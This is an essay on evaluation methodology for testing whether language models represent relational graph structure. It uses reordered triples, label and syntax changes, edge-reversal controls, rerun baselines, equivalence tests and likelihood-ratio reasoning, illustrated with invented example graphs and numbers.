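The question is who stands at the top of Moba's chain of supervisors. The answer is Dalvo, and finding it takes two triples. The second chain prevents a model from finding the answer by looking for the only person without a supervisor. A real test would use more and longer chains, with perhaps 20 triples in each graph. It should also include a run with only the bag of labels as input, as a baseline for accuracy.

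The answer should be a single name, so that a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Cho and colleagues had no trouble comparing answers on a task with three fixed labels. On open questions, 31% of their false alarms arose because the program counted two answers with the same meaning as different.

Invented names prevent the model from answering from memory. In one of Canedo's experiments, the models received triples from a different question but could use their own knowledge. They scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without any triples and 0.006 on the others. The names should also change at random from graph to graph, so that no name is more likely than another to be at the top of a chain. If this works, a model that receives the question without the triples will do no better than guessing.

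### Orderings that differ only in order

A program can shuffle the triples, write them as text, read that text back and compare the result with the original set. This check matters because faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms in Cho and colleagues' study. In one case, a deliberate misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognize.

Canedo notes that RDF formats such as Turtle and JSON-LD regroup triples by subject. This undoes part of the shuffling, so the program should check that the final text contains the same triples as the original, in a different order.

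Shuffling also changes how far apart the needed facts are. In a randomly ordered list of n triples, the two needed triples are on average (n + 1)/3 places apart, which is 7 places in a list of 20. If they were next to each other in the original list, a drop in accuracy after shuffling may come from the extra searching. To rule this out, a researcher can put the two needed triples in the same two places, such as 5th and 12th, in every ordering and shuffle the other 18. Each needed triple should come first in half of the orderings, since models often do better when facts come in the order in which they use them. The researcher can then vary the distance in a separate set of orderings to measure its effect.

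### One change at a time

Herbst and colleagues distinguish labels, order and syntax. A test should change only one of these at a time, because otherwise it is impossible to tell which of them caused a drop in performance. In the table, an arrow means "supervises".

| Change | The graph as written | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Dalvo → Kerin, Kerin → Moba, Tesk → Orlin, Orlin → Pavu | Dalvo |
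| Order | Kerin → Moba, Dalvo → Kerin, Orlin → Pavu, Tesk → Orlin | Dalvo |
| Labels: Dalvo and Pavu trade names | Pavu → Kerin, Kerin → Moba, Tesk → Orlin, Orlin → Dalvo | Pavu |
| Syntax: the same list as JSON | [["Dalvo", "Kerin"], ["Kerin", "Moba"], ["Tesk", "Orlin"], ["Orlin", "Pavu"]] | Dalvo |
| A needed edge reversed | Kerin → Dalvo, Kerin → Moba, Tesk → Orlin, Orlin → Pavu | Kerin |
| An unneeded edge reversed | Dalvo → Kerin, Kerin → Moba, Orlin → Tesk, Orlin → Pavu | Dalvo |

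Reversing an edge that the answer depends on changes the meaning of the input, and it serves the same purpose as the distinction test that Vafa and colleagues paired with compression. The researcher should count how often the model gives the correct new answer, because a model that misinterprets the input may also change its answer.

The last row is a control. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why one is necessary. When the researchers changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed nearly as many, 14.1%, when they only reworded one sentence, so the first figure alone isn't evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. In a smaller model, answers changed more often when the researchers reworded more of the text. A control should therefore alter about as much text as the edit it accompanies. Reversing an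 edge that isn't needed for the answer alters as much text as reversing one that is, but the correct answer stays the same.

### Reruns and written reasoning

A model may give different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) treats this as an established fact and cites several studies. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial systems three times on each document at that setting. In the worst case, a system reached the same decision all three times for only 11% of the documents.

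A single changed answer after reordering is weak evidence that the reordering caused the change. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 cases in which a model had broken a relation and reran each one nine times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 38% failed in half or fewer. The remedy is to send the unchanged prompt as many times as there are orderings and score these reruns the same way.

Each model needs its own baseline. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), rewording the prompts made one small Llama model's scores vary about 58 times as much as rerunning the same prompts unchanged, and more capable models were not consistently more stable. Rerunning prompts is not a substitute for the control edit. Yang and colleagues found 14 effects that exceeded the variation between reruns, but 12 of them were no longer significant when compared with the effects of harmless rewording.

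The whole test should run once with written reasoning, to show how reliable the model is in normal use, and once without it, so that the model cannot sort the triples in writing before it answers.

The final answer should have the same format in both runs. Canedo could not measure how a stricter instruction affected accuracy because the instruction also changed the format of the answers, and a small change to the scoring program reversed the result. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting answers from the same model output on school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

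### Four measures

Suppose that each graph appears in K orderings. Three of the measures use only the model's answers:

- Mean accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct.
- Agreement for a graph is the share of its K(K − 1)/2 pairs of orderings in which the model gives the same answer. The agreement score is the average over all graphs.
- Worst-case accuracy is the share of graphs that the model gets right in every ordering.

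Here is an invented result for five graphs and three orderings, where the model makes at most one mistake per graph:

| Graph | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | 1 |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | 1/3 |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | 1/3 |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | 1/3 |
| 5 | right | right | right | 1 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | |

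Accuracy stays at 80%, but average agreement is 60% and worst-case accuracy is 40%. A model that always gave the same wrong answer for one graph and the right answer for the other four would also have 80% accuracy, but its average agreement would be 100% and its worst-case accuracy 80%.

In real data, too, accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Zhang and colleagues gave a system based on Claude Haiku 4.5 the same medical questions in two file formats. Its accuracy was 55.43% in one and 57.16% in the other, but its decisions differed on 16.14% of the questions. Singh compared language models with compressed versions that use less memory. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of these.

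Worst-case accuracy, the share of graphs a model gets right in every ordering tested, falls as the number of orderings grows, even if order has no effect on the model. A model that is right 95% of the time, with random errors unrelated to order, will get only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the graphs right in all ten orderings. The fair comparison is with the share it gets right in all of ten reruns of a single ordering.

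The fourth measure compares probabilities, which is closest to the criterion of Hoyle and colleagues. If P and Q are the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers in two orderings, and M = (P + Q)/2 is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

where each sum runs over the possible answers k. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two orderings have no possible answer in common. If there are two options and the probability of the first falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the model still gives the same answer, but the divergence is about 0.02. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, this measure detected moderate effects that the share of changed answers almost always missed. It requires access to the model's probabilities, however, which some commercial models, including Claude, do not provide.

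### When a difference is small enough to ignore

Suppose accuracy is 82% in one ordering and 79% in another, and a standard test finds no significant difference. This result does not show that the model is invariant. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, there may be no difference that matters, or there may be one that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect.

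An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter. The researcher first declares a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter, and then tests two hypotheses: that the true difference is above +m, and that it is below −m. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting these bounds in advance.

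The right margin depends on the question. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that weakens a muscle. Acidity could explain the weakening only if it changed by about 0.3 pH units, so a change within ±0.1 would count against that explanation. Similarly, if a model using an order-dependent shortcut would lose 30 points of accuracy when its input is reordered, a change within a 10-point margin would count against that shortcut. Someone who needs a reliable system may want a much smaller margin.

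A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared English and Korean versions of puzzles using a margin of 10 points. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but none of the differences exceeded 4.8 points.

Smaller margins require many more graphs. Singh gives a formula for the number needed to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true difference in accuracy is zero:

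n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · p / m² ≈ 6.18 · p / m²

For two orderings, p is the share of graphs that the model gets right in one ordering and wrong in the other. If p is 5%, a margin of 5 points requires 124 graphs and a margin of 2 points requires 773. If p is 15%, the 5-point margin requires 371. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one.

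### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two models answer questions about 200 graphs. Each graph appears four times: in its original form, again unchanged, written in a new order, and with an edge needed for the answer reversed so that the correct answer changes.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when the prompt is repeated | 97% | 97% |
| Same answer after reordering | 95% | 85% |
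| Different answer after a reversal that requires one | 40% | 95% |

Before the experiment, the researchers set a margin of 6 points for the gap between the first two rows. Model A's gap is 2 points. If the rerun and the reordering affected different graphs, the 90% confidence interval for the change in agreement runs from −5.3 to +1.3 points. This interval is within the margin, so model A passes the order test. With a margin of 5 points, the same data would have been inconclusive, so the researchers must choose the margin before they see the results. Model B's gap is 12 points, with an interval from −16.7 to −7.3, so it fails.

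Model A kept its answer in 60% of the cases where reversing an edge made that answer wrong. It is somewhat sensitive to direction, because it changed its answer in the other 40%, and random variation alone would have changed only about 3%. But because its answer usually did not respond to the direction of an edge that determines the correct answer, its stability after reordering is poor evidence of a structured representation.

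Model B changed its answer after 95% of the reversals but only 15% of the reorderings, so a general tendency to change answers can't explain its response to the reversals. This suggests that model B uses the direction of the edges, but less reliably in some orders than in others. The researchers should still check that its new answers are correct and that it keeps its answer when they reverse an edge that isn't needed for the answer. If its errors are concentrated where the needed triples are far apart, distance is the likely cause. The researchers would have to intervene on the model's hidden states to find out whether those errors arise when the model builds the representation or when it uses it.

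An order test alone would have ranked model A above model B.

### From results to odds

In Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio. Suppose that a model with a structured representation has a 0.9 probability of passing the order test, since it may still make mistakes in some orders, and that a model without one has a probability of 0.6. The ratio for a pass is

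0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

If the odds were even beforehand, a pass raises the probability of a structured representation from 50% to only 60%.

Suppose also that the probability of passing the test with meaning-changing edits is 0.8 with structure and 0.05 without it. The ratio for that test is 0.8/0.05 = 16. If the two results are independent once we know whether the model has a structured representation, the ratios multiply:

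1.5 × 16 = 24

Passing both tests then raises even odds to 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the initial probability was 20%, passing both raises it to 86%, while passing the order test alone raises it to 27%.

The same assumptions apply to models A and B if 40% counts as failing the edits and 95% as passing. Model A passes the order test but fails the edits, so its ratio is 1.5 × (0.2/0.95), or about 0.32, which is evidence against a structured representation. Model B fails the order test but passes the edits, so its ratio is (0.1/0.4) × 16 = 4, which is evidence for a structured representation.

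These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, most of all on the 0.05 probability that a model without structure passes the edits. If a shortcut, such as answering a question by copying the name next to a keyword, raises that probability to 0.2, the ratio for the edits falls from 16 to 4 and the joint ratio from 24 to 6.

The two tests may also not be independent. A model that relies on such a keyword would pass the edits and would also be unaffected by the order of the triples. If every model that passes the edits without representing the structure also passes the order test, the probability that a model without structure passes both is 0.05 instead of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The joint ratio is then 0.72/0.05 = 14.4, slightly less than for the edits alone, so passing the order test adds no evidence that the model represents the structure.

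Researchers can check some of these assumptions by running the test on programs whose method they know, such as one that uses only the bag of labels, one that ignores direction and one that searches the graph correctly. Yang and colleagues validated their method in a similar way. After changing the patient's gender, they asked two models whether the patient was male, and the models changed 87% and 96% of their answers. Such checks show which shortcuts can pass a test, but not how often language models learn those shortcuts, so estimating the probabilities for models without structure still takes some judgement.
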